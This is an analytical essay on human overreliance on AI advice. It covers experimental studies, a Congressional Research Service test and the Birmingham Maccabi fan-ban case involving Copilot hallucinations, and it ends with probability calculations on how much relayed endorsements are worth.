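*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 percent of the time, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3 percent of the time. In the experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI raised it from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake, while the rate of correct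 answers fell from 28 to 10 percent.

The researchers deliberately chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered these questions wrongly almost every time, because following good advice is sensible and would have been hard to tell apart from overreliance. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore show how having a fluent answer available affects people's sense of their own ignorance, but they provide little evidence about how often AI misleads people.

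Financial incentives only modestly increased how often people with AI declined to answer. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With a reminder of this before every question, people with AI declined 8 percent of the time, up from 2 percent without the payments. People without AI declined 41 percent of the time under the same payments.

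Participants did not have to ask for the advice to be affected by it. When it appeared on the screen automatically and no money was at stake, they declined to answer only 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent among people who saw no advice. A congressional aide who looks up a bill in a search engine may now also see an unrequested AI summary above the results. She would have more reason to admit ignorance than participants answering film trivia, because a mistake could hurt her reputation, but her boss would also expect an answer.

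### Do trained people do better?

Anonymous participants in online studies differ from professionals in knowledge, training and what they stand to lose. One direct comparison favours people with training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

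Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of the tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation against a guide.

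When the algorithm was wrong in those rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which include trials with correct advice in the total. Both groups resisted wrong advice far more often than the puzzle solvers did, probably because they had already committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which an aide who starts by asking a chatbot has not done.

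It is unclear whether training made the difference. The cadets took part in 2025, but the data on the public date from 2022, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helps but say they cannot prove it.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well-tested the source was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they read that the algorithm or analyst had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. An intermediary who lacks the expertise to spot an error may have only the source's testing record to go on, so it matters whether she notices it.

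The cadets were no better than the other group at using correct advice. In both groups, about 45 percent of trials counted as rejections of correct advice, although the measure includes people who were simply sure of their first answer. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the danger of such rejections with the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew did not accept this.

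#### Physicians

Like many policy staff, physicians have to make decisions on incomplete evidence and under time pressure. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations for diagnosing written cases. The clinicians became less accurate, so medical training did not protect them from a consistently misleading system.

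Other trials measured whether access to a capable model helped physicians. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although it did well on its own. The physicians must have either not asked for some of its good advice or not used it. In a second trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer to make them. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of these later trials.

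That result casts doubt on human review as a safeguard. A reviewer improves on the model only if she removes more errors than she adds, and she may add more than she removes when the model is better than she is.

### When the AI is rarely wrong

The strongest evidence that experts can rely on AI with little harm comes from a trial with pathologists, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Eight pathologists each examined tissue from 658 lung cases, once with an AI model's suggested diagnosis and once without, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2 percent without the AI and 91.7 percent with it. All eight improved, and the less experienced ones improved most. Pathologists who were right without the AI adopted its wrong diagnosis in only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2 percent).

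This figure is low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. It suggested an incorrect diagnosis in 120 readings (2.3 percent), from 15 cases that each of the eight pathologists examined. In 93 of those readings (77.5 percent), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers to puzzles at a similar rate.

The similarity is partly misleading, because in 81 of the 93 matches the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Pathologists can have been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they made harmful switches in at least three in ten of the readings they had right. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 15 cases.

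The 81 shared errors also show a limit of expert review that has nothing to do with deference. The pathologists tended to misjudge the cases that the AI got wrong. An expert's agreement with a model is weaker evidence if the two tend to err on the same cases, even when she reaches her conclusion separately. This could also apply to a policy analyst who learned from the same flawed literature used to train the model.

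The pathologists also agreed with each other much more when they used the AI. Their agreement score rose from 0.55 to 0.76, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some of this reflects greater accuracy, since pathologists who reach the correct diagnosis also agree with each other. But all eight saw the same AI suggestion, so a patient who got the same diagnosis from two of them would not have two fully independent opinions.

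In this trial, the best support for deferring to AI comes from the advice that pathologists rejected. The AI's suggestion was right in 97.7 percent of readings, while pathologists who also used their own judgement were right in 91.7 percent, so they would have done better by always copying the AI. More than 300 of their mistakes came from rejecting a correct suggestion, far more than came from accepting a wrong one.

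The argument depends on knowing that the AI is this reliable, and the researchers knew because they could compare its suggestions with an established diagnosis for each case. Reliability on one task is also weak evidence of reliability on another. In a separate study of patients at the same hospital, the model was almost perfect at telling benign from malignant biopsies. But when it predicted whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, its score fell from 0.975 on earlier data to 0.849 on new patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An intermediary who trusts a model's summaries because its arithmetic is good similarly assumes that reliability carries over, usually without any data to check this.

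Intermediaries who have seen a model get many answers right may also be worse at catching the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A better model is still beneficial despite this effect. In the pathology trial, fewer than 2 percent of readings ended on a wrong diagnosis that the AI had suggested, whereas pathologists working alone were wrong in almost 17 percent.

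### The Congressional Research Service test

A test at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which employs about 400 analysts and attorneys, comes closer to policy work. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that over two years the service had six AI models summarise about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3 percent of the results met CRS's standards.

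Another outlet, Legis1, which sells legislative data and news, gives the total as 3,000 summaries. Both numbers could be right if the service produced about three summaries per bill, but neither outlet explains the difference, names the six models or gives their release dates. If the two years ended at about the time of the hearing, the oldest tests date from around 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. The service plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in the 2027 fiscal year, and those results will be better evidence about the tools congressional staff use now.

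The service judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, so the 97 percent that failed did not necessarily all contain false statements. An accurate summary could fail because it left out the main provision or sounded partisan.

The test is encouraging evidence about detection. Specialists whose job was to apply written standards did not approve the summaries just because they read well. The American newspapers that printed AI-generated articles with invented quotations either had no such check or had one that failed.

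The conditions made errors easier to catch, though, because the reviewers knew they were testing AI and expected to find faults. An aide pasting a summary into a memo late in the evening is trying to finish the memo. The published figure also counts only rejections, so it does not measure how many of the summaries that passed had errors the reviewers missed.

The other difficulty is the cost of checking. Someone has to read the bill to judge whether a summary is accurate, and that is much of the work of writing the summary. Donfried told the committee that the service needs a "highly skilled human in the loop", and she asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialist staff. Legislators in states where members have no staff cannot buy this kind of review.

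### Does it help to see the reasoning?

Many AI models generate and display a *chain of thought*, text that looks like step-by-step reasoning, before their final answer. Some researchers believe that this display mainly makes an intermediary more trusting, though she might hope to use it to check the steps even if she cannot check the conclusion.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a displayed chain of thought makes a system look like a thinker whose judgement deserves respect. The text may not match the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary of it, or a label such as "evaluating". The paper recommends discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. It does not report an experiment, and it accepts that a displayed chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference.

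Experiments with other kinds of explanation give their worry some support. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations of the AI's recommendations did not remove the harm from biased advice. Bokov and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, cite earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less. This is a particular problem for advocacy groups, since an association that already wants to endorse the bond has little motive to look for flaws in an analysis that supports it.

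A chain of thought can help an intermediary check an AI's answer even if it does not reflect how the model reached that answer. The analyst needs to know whether the bond is worth its cost, and a sound argument supports that conclusion however the model produced it. If the display states that borrowing $100 million at 4 percent for 30 years means repaying about $173 million in equal yearly instalments, she can check that step independently by recalculating the figure.

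Displayed reasoning therefore helps most with errors that are easy to check, provided that someone checks them, and people often don't. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short explanation with every wrong answer, and most people who asked for its help accepted the answer anyway. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of people who see an AI summary in Google's search results click through to verify it against the source. If the analyst lacks the expertise to recognize a mistake, such as the wrong assumption about snowmelt, she may read every step, find each one reasonable, and become more confident in the analysis without gaining any evidence that it is right.

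### Errors that follow a pattern

An analyst who spot-checks a few of a model's outputs assumes the rest are of similar quality. Spot-checking works if errors occur at random, but they may be concentrated in one kind of work. Guo and colleagues found such a pattern when they examined why their lung model was worse at predicting spread to the lymph nodes in new patients.

The model wrongly predicted spread in 95 of the 300 patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but it missed only 8 of the 86 whose cancer had. The rate of false alarms varied between groups, with 4 among 107 patients whose tumours had invaded the surrounding tissue little or not at all, and 18 among 28 patients with squamous cell carcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. The second group is small, but someone who had tested the model only on the first would have thought it excellent.

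This is probably because the model reacted to aggressive-looking features of a tumour, which do not always mean that the cancer has spread. The researchers could find this pattern because they knew which patients' cancer had spread.

Intermediaries who use AI for policy analysis seldom have correct answers to check it against, which makes a pattern of errors much harder to notice. A model might analyze a water bond thoroughly and a prison or border policy thinly, leaving out the best argument for an option. A fact-checker would not catch the omission, because every statement and citation could still be accurate. Comparing the analysis with another group's would not reveal it either if both groups had used the same model and it had left out the same argument each time.

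## What has happened when nobody checked?

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away supporters. The city's Safety Advisory Group had advised Villa not to give Maccabi's supporters tickets, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. The police had defended that recommendation with false claims, some of them from Microsoft's Copilot, and nobody in the force or the group caught them in time.

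Two official investigations make it possible to follow these claims along the chain. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews and reported his findings in a letter to the home secretary. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) is a report by the Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs who also reviewed recordings of the advisory group's meetings and saw police evidence that remains confidential.

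### From Copilot to the ban

A Safety Advisory Group brings together the council, the event's organisers and other bodies to advise on public safety. Birmingham's group depended on the police to tell it how dangerous the visiting fans were, so the police were its intermediary.

The force at first planned for away fans to attend. It had real reasons to worry, since it expected large protests and had reliable intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". But there had also been serious disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, and the MPs concluded that the force's view of that match tipped it towards a ban.

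On 1 October 2025, a West Midlands officer discussed that match with Dutch police commanders in an unrecorded online meeting. He turned his handwritten notes into an email and disposed of them, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

The force's silver commander, who prepared its operational plans, briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October. Cooke found this briefing largely accurate. The next day the gold commander, who was in overall charge, wrote to recommend that the group review whether away supporters should attend. The group's chair replied on 9 October that the proposal had met with "challenge" and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale".

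The gold commander's answer, dated 10 October, contained several false or doubtful statements about Amsterdam. It described the disorder as organised and aimed at Muslims, and alleged that people had ended up in the river. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. AI material had therefore reached the group's chair six days before the group made its decision.

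On 16 October, other officers briefed the group orally, and the group confirmed its advice that Villa should allocate no tickets to Maccabi fans. Cooke found that this briefing did not repeat the letter's errors, but added that those errors would still have been in the two commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

The prime minister publicly called the ban wrong, and the group agreed to reconsider it on 24 October. Its chair asked the police for written evidence that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The silver commander wrote the report, apparently with approval from the force's most senior level. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

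No such match took place. A police interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The match first appeared in the 24 October report, so it cannot have influenced the 16 October decision. But the group had the report when it reconsidered the ban, which stayed in place.

### How much of the error came from AI?

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report. These six show how far they ranged:

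| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The match never took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200 |
| 500–600 Maccabi fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder in Muslim residential areas |
| Those fans threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
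| Those fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke attributed only one error, the West Ham match, to AI, and at least one of the others probably has a human explanation. The Dutch commanders told his inspectors that when they mentioned 5,000 officers to West Midlands Police, they were talking about an Israeli national team match in Paris. The force had recorded the Amsterdam deployment as about 2,000 officers, and the gold commander used that number on 10 October. Two weeks later, the silver commander's report gave the number as 5,000. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, eventually described the larger figure to MPs as a "professional assumption".

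The MPs went further than Cooke about Copilot. They had seen confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers later repeated them to the advisory group and to Parliament. The committee doesn't list these claims, but as an example of the repetition it cites an exchange in which MPs questioned the police about the 500–600 fans, the people in the river and a claim that 200 of the fans had links to the Israeli military.

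These Amsterdam claims mattered far more than the invented match against West Ham, which would not have shown whether Maccabi's supporters were violent even if it had taken place. A report that hundreds of them had hunted for Muslims in Amsterdam gives a city with a large Muslim population a strong reason to keep them out.

Even so, it would be wrong to attribute the ban to an AI error. Cooke concluded that the force showed confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what it already expected. It consulted the Dutch police but not police in countries where Maccabi had played more recently. According to a statement to the House of Commons on 14 January 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), those countries were Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, and matches there had been more peaceful. The force also consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban.

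The timing also suggests that Copilot added support for a conclusion the force already favoured. On 8 October, the gold commander asked the group to review the away fans' attendance, and the national football policing unit told the Home Office that its working assumption was a match without away fans. The letter in which AI material is first known to have appeared came two days later. Someone may have queried Copilot earlier, since neither investigation gives the date of the search. But the force had other reasons for its recommendation, including the expected protests, and might well have made it without Copilot.

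### Who could have caught it?

The person closest to the error was a member of police staff who researched and compiled intelligence for the match. According to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police, this person allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of the briefings. The investigation has not finished.

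The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that could have validated the material, but Cooke found that some of the information in the 24 October report had never passed through it. Cooke also found that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

The force also had documents that contradicted its claim that Maccabi fans had thrown other people into a canal in Amsterdam. Inspectors were told that the force had assessed the official Dutch reports, which confirm that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. Whoever wrote the claim could have found the mistake by checking those reports.

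The advisory group's chair did ask the police for a clearer rationale on 9 October and for a robust written report later in the month. The police answered each request with a document that contained more false claims than the oral briefing before it. The Home Affairs Committee thought the group had given the force an opportunity to "further harden their evidence". Asking an intermediary for more reasons is a useful test if she has reasons to give, but if she is passing on someone else's analysis, she may respond by collecting more of it.

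The MPs criticised the group for failing to appraise the evidence, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. They also recognised that the group's members would not have wanted to second-guess the police on safety. This is largely why people defer to intermediaries, and a council official who distrusted every police briefing would do her job badly.

Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner who oversees the force, was another possible check. He reviewed the force's information on Amsterdam and raised no concerns when he wrote to MPs on 20 November. On 1 December he told them that he had asked Guildford, the chief constable, about inconsistencies and was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries continued. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the force's account. His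 support for the intelligence added little to Guildford's because he relied on Guildford's confidence even though the Dutch report was better evidence.

The claims also reached the public. One officer told inspectors that the force had taken its main media messages from the silver commander's report. People in Birmingham who wanted to know why the city had excluded the visitors heard the police explanation through the press, several links away from anyone who had examined the evidence.

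### Who broke the chain

*The Sunday Times* was the first to make an independent check. It obtained a copy of the written report and asked the Dutch police about some of the details. They replied that they did not recognise parts of the account. The check was independent because the Dutch police could reject the claims and did not rely on Birmingham for their knowledge of Amsterdam. The newspaper published their answer on 23 November, a month after the report and 17 days after the match, too late for any Maccabi supporter to attend.

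The force did not retract its account. Guildford told MPs on 1 December that he had no concern about his officer's record of what the Dutch police had said, and indicated that politicians had pressured the Dutch police to change their story. When MPs asked about the West Ham match, he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and had found the match through a Google search.

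The MPs found that people inside the force knew about the use of AI by the time Guildford testified, but nobody had told him. Evidence from the force suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that he and his assistant chief constable did not initially know of it. He learned of it while the force was responding to the inspectorate, and corrected the record in a letter of 12 January. The MPs accepted that he had not misled them on purpose. They still blamed him for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because they had asked him about AI on 1 December and he had not gone to the source by 6 January.

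Guildford passed on what his staff had told him, so Parliament received wrong answers about where the wrong claim had come from. The advisory group had been misinformed for much the same reason. The force did not tell MPs that the invented match came from Copilot until 80 days after the date of the report.

### What followed

The home secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford, who then announced his retirement and complained of a "political and media frenzy" (Prinsley, 2026, *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders*). He left with almost £60,000, according to *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026). His acting successor apologised to members of the Jewish community.

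In August 2026, after examining more than 600 pieces of evidence, the IOPC announced that it was investigating five people. Three are under investigation for possible gross misconduct, the more serious category: Guildford, a senior officer who led the work on the briefing, and the staff member who allegedly used AI. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The allegation against Guildford is that he may have failed to ensure due diligence on such an influential document. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer, and it stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

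In its announcement, the IOPC says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban. Cooke dates the original decision to 16 October, so the briefing can only have underpinned the decision to keep the ban. A reader who relied on the announcement alone might wrongly conclude that the match Copilot invented was among the group's original reasons for excluding the fans.

The inspectorate's final report followed in September, under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. It called for a government review of safety arrangements at public events and made 36 further recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Most concern matters other than AI, such as training for officers who work with advisory groups. But the report also recommends that chief constables put quality checks on intelligence that staff produce with AI, and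 that members of advisory groups declare when they have used it. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

### Invented references in two government documents

Two other governments published documents with false references, and in both cases journalists found them.

In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a health workforce plan of more than 500 pages, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars. About six months later, *The Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations. Some were to papers that did not exist, and some credited real researchers with work they had not done. The false citations had passed through both Deloitte and the provincial government before they reached the public.

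Deloitte Canada said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of research citations, not to write the report. It agreed to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations. That response could be reasonable, because a recommendation to pay nurses more to stay can be right even if one of the papers cited for it does not exist. But a citation is supposed to show readers what a recommendation is based on, and replacing a false reference with a real one afterwards does not show that anyone consulted the real one when forming the advice.

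A similar problem in South Africa came to light much sooner. In April 2026 the government published a draft national AI policy for public comment, and its reference list included academic articles that did not exist. The communications department had prepared the draft and the cabinet had approved its publication, so the false references again passed through at least two links. The news site News24 exposed them, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft about two weeks after publication. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

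The speed was probably due in part to the document's purpose. A government that publishes a draft for comment invites people to read it critically while it can still be changed easily. The Newfoundland plan was already final, and outsiders saw the Birmingham report, a confidential briefing, only because somebody leaked it. The consequences also weren't in proportion to the harm the errors did. South Africa lost its draft over references that had not yet affected any decision, whereas Deloitte's recommendations survived.

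### The errors that nobody finds

In all three cases, an invented fact exposed the use of AI. Such errors are the easiest to prove. Records show whether a football match took place, and a journal can confirm in minutes that it never published an article. Court decisions that chatbots have invented for lawyers are just as easy to check. Once a reader finds one such error, its author has no good defence and journalists have something to report.

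Mistaken analysis seldom causes a scandal. If a model's argument for a water bond assumes too much population growth, an economist might dispute the assumption, but the association could reply that forecasts differ. No newspaper would report the error as a hallucination, and it would never appear in a list like this one.

The Birmingham report contained both kinds of error. Anyone with a list of past fixtures could show that the West Ham match never took place. The newspaper and the inspectors needed the Dutch police or official Dutch reports to correct the account of Amsterdam. The invented match was absurd enough to make people ask about AI, and the committee found only afterwards that Copilot had also supplied some of the Amsterdam claims. If Copilot had not invented the match, those claims might have been blamed on a police officer's misunderstanding of a video call.

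The case also received unusual scrutiny. The match had drawn in the prime minister, a parliamentary committee, an inspectorate and a misconduct investigator, and investigators could demand emails and interview witnesses. Even then, the force gave two wrong explanations for the invented match before giving the right one. A mistaken paragraph in an ordinary council briefing would not get this kind of scrutiny.

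The known cases are therefore a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Someone relying on them might conclude that the typical AI error is a fabricated source, and that an intermediary who looks up every reference has done enough. Plausible but mistaken analysis could be more common and do more damage, but the public record contains too few cases to confirm this.

The selection of cases also favours AI's critics. Nobody writes a news story about an aide who passed on an unchecked summary that turned out to be correct, or about a model that detected a mistake its user would have made, so counting scandals doesn't show how many accurate analyses passed through the same offices. To estimate how often unchecked analysis is wrong, researchers would have to choose documents at random, including ones nobody has complained about, and have specialists redo the work.

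## How much is an unchecked endorsement worth?

An unchecked endorsement is worth as much as the AI analysis behind it, if nobody garbled the analysis in passing it on. Endorsements from ten groups that repeat the same analysis are worth no more than an endorsement from one. A short calculation with the water bond shows how much a check would add, and how wrong a voter can be if she assumes someone checked.

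### The water bond in numbers

Suppose the voter starts with no idea whether the bond is worth its cost and gives it a probability of 0.5. The AI model judges such bonds correctly 90 percent of the time, whether the bond is sound or not, so it approves 90 percent of sound bonds and 10 percent of unsound ones. (The 90 percent is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, not a measurement.)

Bayes' rule tells her how far to change her mind. It is easiest to use with odds:

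odds after the endorsement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. If the association endorses whatever the AI approves, its endorsement has the same likelihood ratio as the AI's approval, 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The voter's odds become 9 to 1, which is a probability of 9 ÷ 10, or 0.90.

Counting gives the same result. If half of 2,000 bonds are sound, the AI approves 900 sound bonds and 100 unsound ones. The association endorses all 1,000 approved bonds, so 100 of its endorsements are wrong.

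Suppose the association's analyst checks every approval before her board endorses it. She catches 60 percent of the false approvals and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the correct ones. That leaves 855 sound bonds and 40 unsound ones, so the ratio rises to 0.855 ÷ 0.04, or about 21, and the voter's probability rises to 0.955. If she catches only 20 percent of the false approvals, 80 unsound bonds get through and the probability is 0.914, hardly better than with no check.

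| What happened before the endorsement | Chance of endorsement if the bond is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Voter's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through by any number of links | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| One checker who catches 20% of false approvals | 0.855 | 0.08 | 10.7 | 0.914 |
| One checker who catches 60% | 0.855 | 0.04 | 21.4 | 0.955 |
| Two separate checkers who each catch 60% | 0.812 | 0.016 | 51 | 0.98 |

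A check multiplies the likelihood ratio by the share of correct approvals that pass it divided by the share of false approvals that pass it. This factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, for the better checker and about 1.2 for the weaker one, which is close to the 1.16 that Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers achieved with their chatbot. An analyst who rejected a fifth of all approvals at random would look strict but leave the ratio unchanged.

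A weak check can do harm. The analyst who catches 20 percent stops 20 unsound bonds but also blocks 45 sound ones. If voters take a missing endorsement as a sign that a bond is unsound, they misjudge 225 of the 2,000 bonds, compared with 200 if she had simply copied the AI. With the better checker, they misjudge 185. Blocking sound bonds may still be acceptable if wrongly approving a bond does much more harm than wrongly rejecting one, as it could with thirty years of debt.

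The last row of the table matters most for a chain of deference. Suppose the voter sees that the association and her newspaper both endorse the bond, and believes that each separately checked the AI's analysis as well as the better checker would. She puts the probability that the endorsement is right at 0.98, so she expects about 2 percent of such endorsements to be wrong. The endorsements would look the same to her if both had only passed the analysis on, but then 10 percent would be wrong, five times as many as she expects.

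The 0.98 also depends on each checker having the same chance of catching a false approval whether or not the other caught it. The pathologists in Guo and colleagues' trial tended to err on the same cases as their AI, and two policy analysts with similar training may also miss the same errors. If the second checker rejects exactly the bonds that the first would have rejected, her approval adds no evidence and the voter should stay at 0.955.

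The voter's initial estimate also matters. If she thinks only one such bond in twenty is worth its cost, her odds are 1 to 19, and an unchecked approval raises them to 9 to 19, a probability of 0.32. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made the same calculation in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter in the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability. He considered a witness who reports that a white ball was drawn from an urn in which all the other balls are black. With twenty balls and a witness who is right nine times in ten, his formula also gives 0.32. The AI's likelihood ratio is 9 in every case, but that isn't high enough to make a surprising claim believable.

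### Does it matter how many people repeat it?

Goldman's argument about gurus and rumours explains why the first row of the table covers any number of links. Each new repeater multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1. Some philosophers object that people who depend on a source do not always copy it blindly.

Barnett uses an exam example to discuss the objection in *Belief Dependence*. A student who can't solve a logic problem peeks at the papers of three equally good classmates and finds that two agree and the third differs. The majority answer seems more likely to be right until he learns that Chad, one of the two who agree, copied from Beth, the other. But the philosopher Jennifer Lackey points out that Chad might have double-checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable before he copied it. Barnett agrees that Chad's answer adds some support in either case, but none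 if he copied blindly.

Defenders of AI use in policy work could reasonably say that careful intermediaries contribute by vetting the source. This helps when the voter doesn't know how good the AI is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the AI is right 90 percent of the time and that it does no better than a coin toss. On average, she then expects it to approve a sound bond 70 percent of the time and an unsound one 30 percent of the time, so its approval leaves her 70 percent confident that the bond is sound. If she learns that the association adopted the AI only after testing it on old bonds whose results are known, her confidence can rise towards 90 percent. It can't go higher, however many associations have tested the AI, because their tests show that it is usually right but give her no evidence on whether this analysis is one of its mistakes.

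Barnett proposes that one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knows the second could have predicted the first with certainty. A voter who has seen the AI's answer and knows that the association always publishes the AI's answer learns nothing more from the leaflet.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth and argues that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The bond calculation requires only the narrower claim that an intermediary adds nothing if she would have endorsed a false approval as readily as a true one. Few real intermediaries are quite that passive. Most boards would notice if a memo gave the cost of a reservoir as twelve dollars, so their endorsement adds a little protection, but only against mistakes as obvious as that.

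The number of people on one side can therefore be very misleading. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell a chick's sex by how it struts, and one woman tells by how it moves its head. Both methods are 90 percent reliable. If she says female and the millions say male, an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, since one of two equally good methods has failed and he can't tell which. By the same reasoning, an analyst who is right 90 percent of the time by studying the engineers' estimates herself should carry as much weight as fifty groups that quote an equally good AI.

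Groups that separately ask the same AI would tend to share its errors too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations in which correlated advisers showed less visible disagreement than independent ones. Voters are unlikely to correct for this themselves. According to research summarised in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repetition from a single source can sway people about as much as agreement among several, and it can work even when the claim is blatantly false.

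### Copying errors

So far, every link has repeated the AI's verdict accurately. But people also misread summaries, drop the word "not" and attach numbers to the wrong event. West Midlands Police made this last mistake when they turned a remark about 5,000 officers at a match in Paris into a claim about Amsterdam.

Suppose each relay has a 5 percent chance of reversing the verdict. A voter who hears "worth it" may be hearing an approval reported correctly or a rejection reported wrongly, and she has to add up the two possibilities. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, gives this as the general rule for evidence that reaches a court through a witness. After one relay, the probability that the verdict is right is 0.86, the sum of the chance that the AI was right and the relay accurate (0.9 × 0.95) and the chance that the AI was wrong and the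 relay reversed its mistake (0.1 × 0.05). It falls to 0.824 after a second relay and about 0.79 after a third.

For an AI that is right with probability p, and n relays that each reverse the verdict with probability e, the general formula is:

reliability = ½ × (1 + (2p − 1) × (1 − 2e)ⁿ)

With p = 0.9, e = 0.05 and n = 3, this is ½ × (1 + 0.8 × 0.729), or 0.79. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 3.8, although no link in the chain is wrong more than 10% of the time.

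The formula comes from Laplace, who imagined a chain of witnesses, each telling the next which ticket came out of an urn. He worked out how each new witness changes the probability that the report is true. With only two tickets, his answer is the expression above. As the chain grows, the probability falls towards what it would have been with no testimony. For a bond that started at 0.5, an endless chain of slightly careless relays returns the voter's probability to 0.5.

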